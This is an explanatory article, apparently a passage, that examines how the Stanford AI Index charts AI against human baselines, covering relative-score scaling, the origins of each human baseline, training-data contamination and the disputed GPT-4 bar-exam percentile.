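# The Stanford AI Index charts of AI surpassing human baselines

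## What do the charts show, and how were they reported?

The AI Index is a yearly report on artificial intelligence from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), came out in April 2026. The charts that compare AI with people are in its chapter on technical performance. For most of these comparisons, the Index team collects scores from other people's tests, which it finds in leaderboards, public repositories and company announcements. The technical chapter, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), states that the team assumes company-reported results are accurate.

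A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. ImageNet, for instance, tests whether a system can name what is shown in a large collection of labelled pictures. The human baseline is the single score that represents human performance on a benchmark chart. It usually appears as a flat line, regardless of whose performance it is based on. A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish between systems. Scores can also stop rising because a test is too hard, as Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) notes in a footnote, but this is not saturation.

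### The separate charts of 2023

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* charted each benchmark separately, in its own units. Four of the charts included a human baseline, and on three of them the best AI system of 2022 scored above it.

- Visual Question Answering (VQA) consists of open-ended questions about images. Google's PaLI scored 84.3% against a baseline of 80.78%.
- SuperGLUE combines eight English-language tasks into one score. A model called Vega reached 91.3 against 89.8.
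- Abductive Natural Language Inference (aNLI) tests whether a system can pick the likelier explanation of incomplete facts. A man comes back from dinner to find his car window smashed and his laptop gone, and the sensible conclusion is theft. The top score was 93.65% against 92.9%.
- Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR) also uses questions about images, but the system must choose both the right answer and the right reason for it. Here AI was still behind, at 75.6 against 85.

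These leads were small, but the charts made them look larger. The SuperGLUE chart's labeled axis runs from 85 to 91, so a 1.5-point lead takes up about a quarter of its height.

The edition also had no human line for 19 of the 23 benchmarks in its summary of saturation. These included ImageNet and Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, on which the best model scored 75.2%.

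### The combined chart of 2024

A year later the Index team plotted nine benchmarks over time on one chart, with a single horizontal line for "human baseline". The nine were ImageNet, VQA, VCR, SuperGLUE, aNLI, MMLU, two versions of the reading-comprehension test SQuAD, and MATH, a set of competition-level mathematics problems. The team chose one benchmark to represent each task.

According to the accompanying text, AI passed the human baseline on image classification in 2015, the easier of the two reading tests in 2017, visual reasoning in 2020, and natural language inference in 2021. At the end of 2023, it was still below the baseline on visual commonsense reasoning (VCR) and competition mathematics (MATH). The date for natural language inference conflicts with the previous edition, in which Stanford HAI wrote that the aNLI baseline had stood until 2022. There is no doubt that AI passed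 this baseline, but aNLI only appeared in 2019, so the discrepancy determines whether the baseline lasted two years or three. That matters to anyone using the chart to argue that baselines are falling faster.

Each line plots the best score each year, regardless of which system achieved it. In 2022, PaLI held the record on VQA, Vega on SuperGLUE and Flan-PaLM on MMLU. The chart therefore combines results from different systems, and it does not show that any one system could do all nine tasks at a human level.

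The combined chart also leans towards old benchmarks. Six of its nine lines track benchmarks that the Index had otherwise retired, and all six are above the human line. Stanford HAI left both SQuAD tests out of the 2023 edition because nobody had posted new records on them. In 2024 it dropped ImageNet, VQA, SuperGLUE and aNLI from the body of the chapter, citing saturation. Of the three benchmarks still in use, two were below the human line. The third, MMLU, had been well below it a year earlier.

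### How the scaling works

Nine tests with different units and baselines need a common scale. The chart plots a relative score, which is a model's score divided by the human baseline:

relative score = 100% × (model's score ÷ human baseline)

A footnote in Stanford HAI's 2024 edition gives the reading: 105% means that a model performs 5% better than the baseline.

On MMLU, for example, the human baseline is 89.8% and the best model of 2022 scored 75.2%. The model's score is 0.837 times the baseline, so the chart shows it at 84%.

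That looks close to human level partly because zero on the chart means zero correct answers, a score hardly anyone gets on a multiple-choice test. MMLU's questions have four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%, which the chart shows as 28% of the human baseline of 89.8%.

Other well-known charts set the zero point differently. A 2023 chart in TIME magazine, with data from the AI company Contextual AI, puts an early model's score on each benchmark at 0% and the human score at 100%. Our World in Data, a research and data site, plotted the same kind of data with the early score at −100 and the human score at 0. On MMLU, the first models scored 32.4%, which is 57.4 points below the human baseline. The 2022 model had closed 42.8 of those points, or 75% of the gap, which would be about −25 on Our World in Data's scale. Measured from the guessing level of 25% instead, the model had closed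 77% of the gap.

So the same test result can appear as 84%, 77% or 75% of the way to human performance. A line reaches the human mark at the same time on all these scales, when the raw score equals the baseline, but its steepness depends on the scale. Charts like TIME's start every line at the bottom, however good the first model was, so progress looks more uniform and more sudden than on the AI Index chart.

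Above the human line there is a further difficulty. No model can score more than 100% on a test, so the highest possible relative score is 100 divided by the baseline, and the ceiling differs from line to line. Applied to the 2022 scores, the formula gives:

| Benchmark | Best score, 2022 | Human baseline | Relative score | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | 84.3 | 80.78 | 104% | 124% |
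| SuperGLUE | 91.3 | 89.8 | 102% | 111% |
| aNLI | 93.65 | 92.9 | 101% | 108% |
| VCR | 75.6 | 85.0 | 89% | 118% |
| MMLU | 75.2 | 89.8 | 84% | 111% |

A perfect system would appear on the chart at 108% for aNLI and 124% for VQA, with the gap due only to the lower human score on VQA. A reader would see the VQA result as a much larger lead over humans.

Equal heights on the charts are also hard to compare. On MMLU, a relative score of 105% corresponds to a raw score of 94.3. That is 5.7 points short of 100, 44% less than the human baseline's shortfall of 10.2 points. On VQA, a relative score of 105% corresponds to a raw score of 84.8, and the shortfall is only 21% smaller, at 15.2 points compared with 19.2 for the human baseline.

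Stanford HAI warned readers under its 2023 chart of percentage improvements not to compare benchmarks with one another, because each has different parameters. The 2024 footnote describes the new scaling as a standard metric for comparing different benchmarks. Dividing by the baseline puts human performance at the same level for every test, but it does not make a point gained on one test equivalent to a point gained on another.

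### What the report claimed and what the press added

The first highlight of the 2024 technical chapter reads, "AI beats humans on some tasks, but not on all." Stanford HAI named image classification, visual reasoning and English understanding as areas where AI had passed human performance on several benchmarks. It listed competition-level mathematics, visual commonsense reasoning and planning as areas where AI trailed.

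In the same report's opening message, its co-directors, Ray Perrault and Jack Clark, made a bolder claim, writing that AI systems "routinely exceed human performance on standard benchmarks". They still mentioned benchmarks but left out the qualifiers "some" and "not on all".

The press coverage went further. Nature's headline was "AI now beats humans at basic tasks", followed by a call for new benchmarks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later disputed the headline. New Atlas, a technology news site, ran the headline "AI now surpasses humans in almost all performance benchmarks".

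The step from test scores to human ability came from the report, not the journalists. The text beside the chart refers to AI performance that can "surpass human capabilities across a range of tasks". The phrase "basic tasks" also has some basis, since Stanford HAI described the tasks still below the human baseline as more complex and labelled one of the SQuAD tests "basic-level reading comprehension". But Nature's headline generalized from a handful of tasks, each represented by one benchmark, to basic tasks as a whole.

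New Atlas limited its claim to benchmarks but overstated its scope. Seven of the chart's nine lines were above the human baseline, which might count as "almost all" of the chart, but the chart was not a fair sample of the tests in use. The same chapter introduced 18 newly featured benchmarks, and only one of them, MATH, was on the chart. The others included SWE-bench, which tests whether systems can repair real software, and MMMU, which consists of college-level questions that combine text with diagrams, tables and other images. The best system of 2023 solved 4.4% of the SWE-bench problems. The best MMMU score at the end of that year was 59.4%, compared with a human baseline of 82.6%, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). On the combined chart, MMMU would have been at 72% of the human baseline.

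### The chart in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 chart had eight lines. The team removed VCR, aNLI and the easier SQuAD test. It added MMMU, a college-level test that mixes text with images, and GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. AI passed the human baseline on MATH, and the best systems were now 7.9 percentage points ahead. On MMMU, the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 78.2%, still 4.4 points below the human baseline. Stanford HAI concluded that "there are very few task categories where human ability surpasses AI".

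The 2026 chart kept all the earlier benchmarks and added three, for a total of eleven lines. The new benchmarks were AIME, a mathematics competition; OSWorld, in which an AI agent carries out tasks on a real computer; and SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench whose problems people have checked. The last two were the ones Stanford HAI described as still below the human baseline. On OSWorld, the best model completed 66.3% of the tasks and computer science students completed about 72%, so the model's relative score was 92%. On GPQA Diamond, the top score was 93% and the human baseline was 81.2%, for a relative score of 115%.

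Whether the leading model beats the human baseline on MMMU depends on which baseline is used. The 2025 edition uses a human score of 82.6%, while the MMMU page of the 2026 edition uses 88.6%, the score of the best human expert. The leading model on that page, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 88.2%, well above the older baseline but 0.4 points below the newer one. Even so, Stanford HAI's top takeaways for the 2026 edition list multimodal reasoning among the areas where models "meet or exceed" human baselines.

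The choice of tests still affects how close AI appears to human performance. The 2026 chapter includes several other tests with human baselines, and AI was further behind on some of them than on anything in the combined chart. On GAIA, a test of multistep assistant tasks, the top AI score was 74.5% and the human score was 92%, so AI reached 81% of the human baseline. On reading analog clocks, the best model scored 50.6% and people about 90%, which puts AI at 56% of the baseline. Stanford HAI cautions that the chart covers tasks suited to structured evaluation and may not capture everything that real-world use requires.

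### "60% to near 100%" on SWE-bench Verified

The 2026 edition's figure for SWE-bench Verified has proved especially easy to misread. In this test, a model receives a body of code and a description of a fault, and must write a working fix. According to the technical chapter, performance rose "from approximately 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025". Taken alone, this suggests that AI now fixes nearly every fault in the test.

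The percentages come from the combined chart and are scores relative to the human baseline. The list of takeaways at the front of the report has the fuller wording, "near 100% of meeting the human baseline". The share of problems solved is lower. As of February 2026, Claude 4.5 Opus led the chapter's SWE-bench chart with 76.8% solved, and several competitors were between 70% and 76%.

The passage about the jump doesn't give the human baseline, but if a raw score in the high seventies comes out close to 100%, the baseline must be near the high seventies too.

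The starting point of 60% is harder to explain. Stanford HAI's 2025 edition gave a raw SWE-bench score of 71.7% for 2024. For that to equal 60% of the human baseline, the baseline would have to be about 119%, but the maximum score is 100%. The two editions must use different results for the same year. Perhaps the newer series leaves out scores that developers obtained with their own agent software, since the SWE-bench page of the 2026 edition compares only runs that used one common agent program. The published raw scores rose about five points over the year, from 71.7% to 76.8%, though differences in test set-up make that comparison rough too.

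The short version of the result is the one that spread. The Decoder, in *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026), wrote that performance on the benchmark "jumped from 60 to nearly 100 percent in a single year". That sentence omits the fact that the leading system in the chapter's chart still failed on almost a quarter of the problems.

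## Who are the humans in the human baseline?

The human line looks the same on the AI Index charts for every benchmark, but its source varies. The ImageNet baseline is the score of one person who had practised for the test. The MMLU baseline is a score that nobody actually achieved. Many of the other baselines come from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

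Most of these baselines come from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and the researchers often had modest aims. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang tested people on SQuAD 2.0 to confirm that their questions were clean (*Know What You Don't Know*, 2018). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues called their comparison with people "rough but informative" (*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, 2021). The table traces eight of the nine baselines in the 2024 chart.

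| Benchmark | Who took the test | Sample | Method | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | One trained annotator | 1,500 images | Five guesses per image | 94.9% (5.1% error) |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Crowdworkers | Whole test set | One worker's answer compared with other workers' answers | 86.8 in the first paper, 91.2 later |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Crowdworkers | Whole test set | Majority vote, 4.8 answers per question on average | 89.5 |
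| SuperGLUE | Mostly crowdworkers | Varies by task, from 100 questions upwards | Mostly majority vote | 89.8 |
| aNLI | Crowdworkers | Test set | Majority vote of three | 91.4% in the paper, 92.9% in the AI Index |
| VCR | Two groups of five crowdworkers | 200 questions | Majority vote | 85.0% |
| MMLU | Nobody | None | Estimate from exam results and guesses | 89.8% |
| MATH | One olympiad medallist | 20 problems | One hour, by hand | 90% |

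On VCR, two groups of people split the task that a model does in full. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018), which introduced the test, describes five workers who answered the questions and five others who chose the reasons. The first group got 91% right and the second 93%, and both parts were right for 85% of questions.

The choice between the two human figures for aNLI matters because AI and human scores were close. *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), which introduced the test, gives human accuracy as 91.4%, while the AI Index gives 92.9%. The top AI score of 2022, 93.65%, is 2.25 points above the first figure but only 0.75 points above the second. A system that scored between the two would have passed only the lower one, which may be why two editions of the Index give different years for AI surpassing the human baseline.

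### ImageNet

In the ImageNet competition, a system gets five guesses at the label of each picture. The top-5 error is the share of pictures for which all five guesses are wrong. The organisers, Russakovsky and colleagues, built a web page where people could do the same task, and described it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The page showed each picture beside a searchable list of 1,000 categories, each with 13 example photographs.

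Untrained people found this extremely hard, most often because they did not know the right category existed. The team therefore relied on two annotators who practised first. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images with an error rate of 5.1%. The other practised on only 100, then labelled 258 with an error rate of 12.0%. They averaged about one image a minute, although a picture of an unusual dog or bird could take several minutes.

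The 5.1% became the figure to beat. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) presented the first published system to beat it, which fits the AI Index's date. If the baseline were the second annotator's 12.0%, AI would have passed it in 2013, when an entry called Clarifai reached 11.7%.

On the 204 images that both annotators labelled, the first made 11 mistakes and the second made 24, so the gap between them is not just due to which images they were given. Practice is the more likely cause, since almost half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking the right category.

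They also tended to get different images wrong, and only five of the 204 were missed by both. If an image counts as correct when either person got it right, the human error rate is about 2.4%, compared with 4.9% on the same images for GoogLeNet, the best system of 2014. This pooled score is generous, because a real pair would have to work out which of them was right, but it suggests a small team could have set a much tougher baseline than either person alone.

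### MMLU

The MMLU baseline of 89.8% is an estimate. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) used the 95th-percentile score of test-takers on the real exams behind the questions. For the US medical licensing exam, this was around 87%. Where they had no such figure, they made an "educated guess".

The baseline describes someone in the top 5% of candidates in medicine, law, physics and the rest of the 57 subjects. Probably no such person exists, so the baseline is closer to the combined performance of a group of specialists. The exam results also come from people sitting the official exams, while the models answered questions that students had collected from free online sources, including practice papers.

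Hendrycks and colleagues gave the test to crowdworkers without special training, who scored 34.5%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. In the same paper, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%. The AI Index divides a model's score by the human baseline, which would put GPT-3 at 49% of the expert estimate but 127% of the crowdworkers' score.

AI passed the crowdworkers in 2020, the year MMLU came out, and the expert estimate only in 2023. Either date is defensible. The first comes from comparing AI with people who had mostly never studied the subjects, and the second from comparing it with strong exam candidates in every subject at once.

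### MATH

For MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues drew 20 problems at random from the 5,000 in the test set and gave them to six university students. The students had an hour and had to do all calculations by hand. Their scores out of 20 were 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18.

A computer science PhD student who did not like mathematics had the lowest score, 40%. Two people scored 90%. One had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, and the other had a perfect score in an American school competition and had reached the national olympiad several times. The average of all six was 72%.

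The AI Index uses 90% as the human baseline, so a model that solved 60% of the problems would appear at 67% of the baseline. If it used the PhD student's score of 40% instead, the same model would appear at 150%.

Even as a measure of one medallist, 18 out of 20 is imprecise, because one more slip would have cost five points. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of scores that the medallist might plausibly get on the whole test:

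(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed score of 0.9, n is the number of problems (20), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from 70% to 97%, so a model that scores 75% could be better or much worse than this medallist.

By the 2025 edition of the Index, the best systems scored 97.9%, which is 7.9 points above the baseline and just outside the range. The exact binomial interval, a more cautious method, gives a range of 68% to 99%, which includes that score. AI had probably passed the medallist by then, at least under the one-hour rule, but 20 problems are too few to show exactly when.

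### SQuAD and SuperGLUE

In SQuAD, a reader has to find the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question. The main measure, F1, is the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer. If there are several reference answers, the best match counts.

Crowdworkers wrote both those reference answers and the answers used as the human baseline. Each SQuAD 1.1 test question had at least three answers. *SQuAD* (2016) treated the second as the human attempt and the others as the reference, which gave a human F1 of 86.8. Most of the mismatches were in wording, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". A person who understood the passage perfectly could still lose points for including a few more words than another worker did. Models also had a slight advantage because they could match any of the answers, including the one used as the human attempt.

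Other measurements of human performance on SQuAD produced different scores. *NewsQA* (2016), by a competing team, gives 90.5 as the SQuAD team's figure but reports 80.7 using its own method. In 2018, Rajpurkar and colleagues listed 91.2 and warned that it was probably too low because it was based on one person's answer per question.

That range is wide enough to change the date when AI passed the human baseline. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) used a baseline of 91.22 and gave the date as September 2018. AI would have passed the 80.7 baseline by 2017, when a system called DocQA scored 81.0. The 2024 edition of the Index also gives 2017, so it may have used a lower baseline or a different measure.

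Rajpurkar and colleagues changed the method for SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that can't be answered from the passage. They paid new crowdworkers $10.50 an hour, asked them to spend a minute on each question, and took a majority vote, which gave a human score of 89.5. Because voting removes many careless mistakes, this method estimates people's ability better but is less accurate about how a single crowdworker performs.

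SuperGLUE's baseline is also 89.8, and it averages human scores on eight tasks from five studies. *SuperGLUE* (Wang et al., 2019) measured the scores for four of the tasks. Crowdworkers were trained on up to 30 examples, and only those who did at least as well as the median worker were kept. Five people then answered each question, and the majority answer counted. For three of the four tasks, the sample was 100 questions.

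The other four scores came from earlier work:

- For deciding whether one statement follows from another, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, had trained workers label 500 examples, at an average of $17 an hour.
- For a task about news articles, *ReCoRD* (2018) compared one extra worker's answer per question with the reference answers.
- For a reading task with several correct answers, four native speakers voted on 166 examples.
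- For judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the score is a plain average of individual results, with no vote.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) gives the last two descriptions. The SuperGLUE baseline therefore mixes individuals with voting groups, and a model that beats it has not beaten a typical person or a consistent panel.

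Some of the samples are also too small to show that AI systems outperform people. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the voting crowdworkers got 89 out of 100 right. The 95% Wilson interval for that score is 81% to 94%. The five leading systems in 2023 scored between 90.5% and 92.4%, all inside that interval.

Wang and colleagues also left out several candidate tasks because BERT, a leading language model of the time, had already beaten their human baseline or come close. On one, which asked whether two similar sentences meant the same thing, BERT scored 91.9% and the crowdworkers 84%. Excluding these tasks was sensible for a benchmark meant to leave room for progress, but it is partly why AI started below the human baseline on SuperGLUE.

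### Average people, experts and the best human

The right group to test depends on the question. A company that wants to know whether AI can do a specialist's work needs specialists in the baseline, while a claim about "humans" in general suggests ordinary people. The combined chart obscures this difference by showing every baseline as the same line, even though SQuAD's comes from crowdworkers and MMLU's from an imagined top candidate.

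The newer lines also use different kinds of people as baselines. The OSWorld baseline is students, and the MMMU baseline in the 2026 edition is the best individual expert, whose score most experts would by definition fail to match.

Even small differences in recruitment can matter. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people and language models could tell if "they" referred to one person or several. Local students with expertise in English got 80.8% right. Crowdworkers got about 69%, whether or not they described themselves as experts in English. A model that scored 75% would be above a human baseline set by the crowdworkers but below one set by the students.

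The experts are also not always easy to identify. *Soohak* (2026), a mathematics benchmark that ranges from olympiad problems to research questions, tested five teams of five people on 79 problems. A team of mathematics students with olympiad experience did best, ahead of the team of researchers with PhDs. Readers can see this because *Soohak* reports each team's results separately instead of giving a single human baseline.

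Some charts avoid the problem by using a perfect score as the human baseline. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets it at 100% for household chores and for a set of simulated office tasks, on the grounds that people do such things routinely. That is a reasonable way to indicate that people can do the tasks, but a poor estimate of what they would score. OSWorld also consists of everyday computer tasks, and the students failed more than a quarter of them.

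### Criticism of the baselines

Tedeschi and colleagues made the best-known case against the SQuAD and SuperGLUE comparisons. At the time of their 2023 paper, the top systems beat humans on six of ten SuperGLUE tasks. The ten include two diagnostic tests that don't count toward the main score. Those systems are now obsolete, but the AI Index still plots the human baselines.

Their first complaint was that humans answered only 100 BoolQ questions, about 3% of the test set, while the systems answered the whole set. Using a random sample mainly makes the human score less precise and does not favour either side.

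The complaints about effort are more serious. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD to $23.75 for the workers the SuperGLUE team hired, and pay for some tasks was never published. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay held human scores down. They did not pay a second group more to test this, and the tasks differ in difficulty, so the size of the effect is unknown. They also found that some official answers were wrong or ambiguous, and that information about the workers and their instructions was missing.

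They wrote that there was no real evidence that language models were superhuman. They did not conclude that humans were still better either, because without results from a fair set-up, "we cannot even claim the opposite".

The problems with human baselines go well beyond a few old language tests. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined human baselines for newer, general-purpose models. They drew on research on measurement and AI evaluation to recommend how to design, run and report a human baseline, then turned the recommendations into a checklist and applied it to 115 baselines. They found that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between humans and AI reliably.

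*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, gives an idea of what better documentation involves. Developers who follow it must state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. They must also report any differences between the human and AI tests and, if there is no human baseline, explain why.

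By this standard, the MATH baseline is better than its small size suggests, because Hendrycks and colleagues published all six scores, along with the time limit, the ban on calculators and a line about each person's background. A reader who thinks an olympiad medallist is the wrong comparison can use someone else's score. For MMLU, the same group reported the crowdworkers' score in one sentence and didn't say how many workers took part or how many questions they answered.

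### How much a weak baseline matters

A score of 60% means little to someone who has not seen the questions. It helps to know that a PhD student got 40% and a medallist 90%, even if both figures are rough. *Soohak* gives this as its reason for testing people, and Wei and colleagues, despite their criticism, call human baselines vital for interpreting AI results.

A rough baseline can also support a firm conclusion if the gap is large enough. For a human score near 90%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points with 100 questions, 2.6 points with 500 and 1.5 points with 1,500. Distinguishing the 0.75-point lead on aNLI from sampling error would take a human sample of around 4,500 questions. By contrast, the best SQuAD 1.1 system of 2020 scored 95.4, above all four human figures for that test. The same reasoning works when AI is behind. On VCR, the interval around the human score runs from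 79% to 89%, so the best system of 2022, at 75.6%, was clearly below the human baseline.

A large lead can also settle arguments about which people to use as the baseline. A model that scores above 89.8% on MMLU has beaten both the expert estimate and the crowdworkers, so the choice between them affects only the date when AI is said to have passed humans.

A large lead over a human baseline doesn't make up for having measured people under a handicap. The medallist's two mistakes on MATH were small arithmetic slips, and Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at 100% in theory, given enough time. The 90% line shows what an excellent young mathematician can do in three minutes per problem without a calculator. With a free afternoon, the same person might score too high for any model to lead.

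## Had the models already seen the questions?

The people whose scores set the human baselines usually saw each question for the first time when they took the test, but a language model may have been trained on it. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text from the internet, and many benchmarks are online, often with their answers. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

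In the simplest case, someone posts a test file in a public repository, a web crawler collects it, and the model trains on an exact copy. But people also discuss test questions on forums, translate them, and publish practice problems that differ only in names and numbers. These paraphrases and near-duplicates can also reveal answers, and they are much harder to find. Scores can be inflated even if the test never entered the training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) suggest in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* that this could happen when developers collect training data that resembles a benchmark or release whichever version of a model scores best on it.

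### Official training sets

ImageNet, SQuAD and SuperGLUE each have a training set for developers to use and a separate test set whose answers the organisers keep private. Many systems on the early chart lines reached their scores by training on the official training set. The test questions were still new to these systems, so this is not contamination, but it makes them specialists with far more practice at the format than the crowdworkers in the baseline.

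Researchers usually test later language models after general training, with at most a few worked examples in the prompt. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU this way. It also beat the best earlier systems, including those with benchmark-specific training, on every benchmark in the same comparison except DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic. GPT-4 scored 80.9 on DROP, while a system trained for that benchmark scored 88.4.

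OpenAI included parts of the training sets of MATH and GSM8K (a set of grade-school word problems) in GPT-4's training data. It advised readers to treat GPT-4's 92.0% on GSM8K as something between a general model's result and a specialist's. Unlike this use of training sets, the case of another benchmark, BIG-bench, was contamination. OpenAI found that portions of BIG-bench had entered the training data by accident, and left the benchmark out of its results.

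### GPT-4's exams

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with results on more than 30 exams and contests written for people. The most famous was the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for lawyers in many US states. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI put at around the top 10% of test-takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213, around the bottom 10%.

For most exams, OpenAI used either recent official papers that were publicly available or practice papers from study books it had bought. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 saw some worked examples, wrote an explanation and then chose a letter. OpenAI usually tried out its method on one paper, then ran the final paper once. Contractors with grading experience marked the essays, and OpenAI converted the combined scores to percentiles using published score distributions. Researchers from Casetext, a legal technology company, and Stanford's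 CodeX centre ran the bar exam separately.

To check for contamination, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from each question and picked three random strings of 50 characters. It counted the question as contaminated if any of the three appeared in the pre-training data. OpenAI then recalculated the score without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

| Exam | Contaminated questions | Score on all questions | Score without them |
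|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 0% | 298 (~90th percentile) | 298 (~90th) |
| SAT Math | 7% | 710 (~91st) | 700 (~89th) |
| GRE Quantitative | 35% | 163 (~80th) | 165 (~85th) |
| LSAT | 39% | 163 (~88th) | 169 (~97th) |
| GRE Writing | 100% | 4 out of 6 (~54th) | None left to score |

OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect. GPT-4's results on the LSAT, the US law school admission test, support this. It got 64% of the contaminated questions right and 84% of the others, whereas memorised answers would have raised its score on the contaminated ones. On the multiple-choice part of the AP English Literature exam, it got 76% of the contaminated questions right and 60% of the others, but only ten questions were uncontaminated.

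The check has serious limits, several of which OpenAI acknowledged. It ignored the answers, so a match might mean only that the model had seen a reading passage. It could also miss reworded questions. If a tenth of a question's 50-character strings survive in an edited copy, the check's three random picks have a 27% chance of finding one (1 − 0.9³). If someone changes a name or number every 40 characters, no 50-character string survives and the check finds nothing. OpenAI did not check the smaller dataset from the last stage of training, though it thought contamination there unlikely.

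### Old problems and new problems

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called OpenAI's method "superficial and sloppy" in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. They recommended comparing texts by meaning, which can catch paraphrases, but conceded that there is no objective threshold for when two texts are too similar.

Their main evidence came from a different test, which compares a model's results on questions published before and after its training data ends. For GPT-4 that cutoff was September 2021. Horace He, whose result they cite, gave GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If the old and recent problems had been equally hard for GPT-4, the chance of all ten successes falling on the old ones would be 1 in 184,756.

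Narayanan and Kapoor then tested GPT-4 on problems from different times in 2021. It regularly solved easy ones from before September 5, but none from after September 12. Given only the title of a problem, it could also produce a link to the contest the problem came from, although it had no internet access.

*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo did better on programming problems that appeared on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but only if the problems dated from before the models' training cutoff. If widely shared problems were just easier, the models should have done better on the later ones too. This makes it less likely that the models did worse on new problems simply because they were harder than old ones, even within the "easy" category.

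None of this undermines GPT-4's published Codeforces score, because OpenAI had used recent contests and GPT-4's rating of 392 put it below the 5th percentile. But the comparison does show that a model can look competent on old problems and fail on new ones of the same type. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that OpenAI could have avoided this problem on its other exams, but they couldn't sort those questions by date. Separately, they argued that exams made for people don't measure the same thing in models.

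They made an exception for the bar exam, inferring that the outside researchers had written new questions, but the multiple-choice questions were official ones that the exam's makers had already released. OpenAI found no matches for them in its training data, which is reassuring, although its method would have missed paraphrases.

### The bar exam percentile

The best-documented problem with the bar exam result is who the model was compared with. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to trace the 90th-percentile figure. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for the figure. The closest match he found was a chart from the February sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates.

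Martínez recalculated GPT-4's position against other groups, taking the score of 298 as given.

| Comparison group | Overall | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers, Illinois | ~90th | ~95th | ~69th |
| July test-takers, Illinois | ~68th | ~86th | ~48th |
| First-time test-takers | ~62nd | ~79th | ~42nd |
| People who passed | ~48th | ~69th | ~15th |

The last two rows are estimates, because nobody publishes the full distributions. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve. First-time candidates average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and the exam's makers scale the written half to match, so he put the average total at 287.6. He worked out the spread of scores from the pass rate in New York:

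standard deviation = (passing score − average score) ÷ z

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve that matches the share of people who failed. His overall result for first-time candidates implies a standard deviation of about 34 points, so GPT-4 was only about 0.3 standard deviations above the average. Among people who scored at least 270, the most common passing mark, the same figures put GPT-4 at about the 45th percentile. Martínez gives the 45th percentile in his detailed results and the 48th in his summary, both slightly below the middle of the people who qualified.

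He also questioned how the written part was marked. The graders were lawyers but had no training in marking the bar exam, and they compared GPT-4's answers with sample good answers from Maryland instead of using the official scoring guide. On the multiple-choice part, he got almost the same result as the original, 75.6% correct compared with 75.7%. But GPT-4 got 70.9% right with a bare instruction and 79.5% with a tailored prompt that included worked examples.

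According to VnExpress, in *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who ran the exam reject Martínez's conclusion. There is little doubt that GPT-4 passed, since it scored 28 points above the usual passing mark. But "top 10%" compares GPT-4 with other test-takers, and Martínez makes a good case that they were mostly repeat candidates.

### Exam results alongside a human-baseline chart

The exam scores soon became part of the same argument as the charts. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. To show how fast AI was improving, he presented an Our World in Data chart comparing AI scores with human performance and, shortly after it, OpenAI's exam percentiles. He concluded that "we're literally running out of benchmarks".

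The chart and the exam results have different weaknesses, though they seem to confirm each other independently. The chart includes ImageNet, where specialised systems trained on the official training set, while the exam results come from GPT-4, a general model trained on much of the internet. Aschenbrenner wrote that GPT-4 beat the vast majority of high school students "on everything from AP exams to the SAT". OpenAI's table has exceptions, including the AP English Literature exam, where GPT-4 scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles.

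His broader forecast has held up well. He expected AI to beat GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, within one or two generations of models, and the leading score is now well above the human baseline.

### A newly written twin of GSM8K

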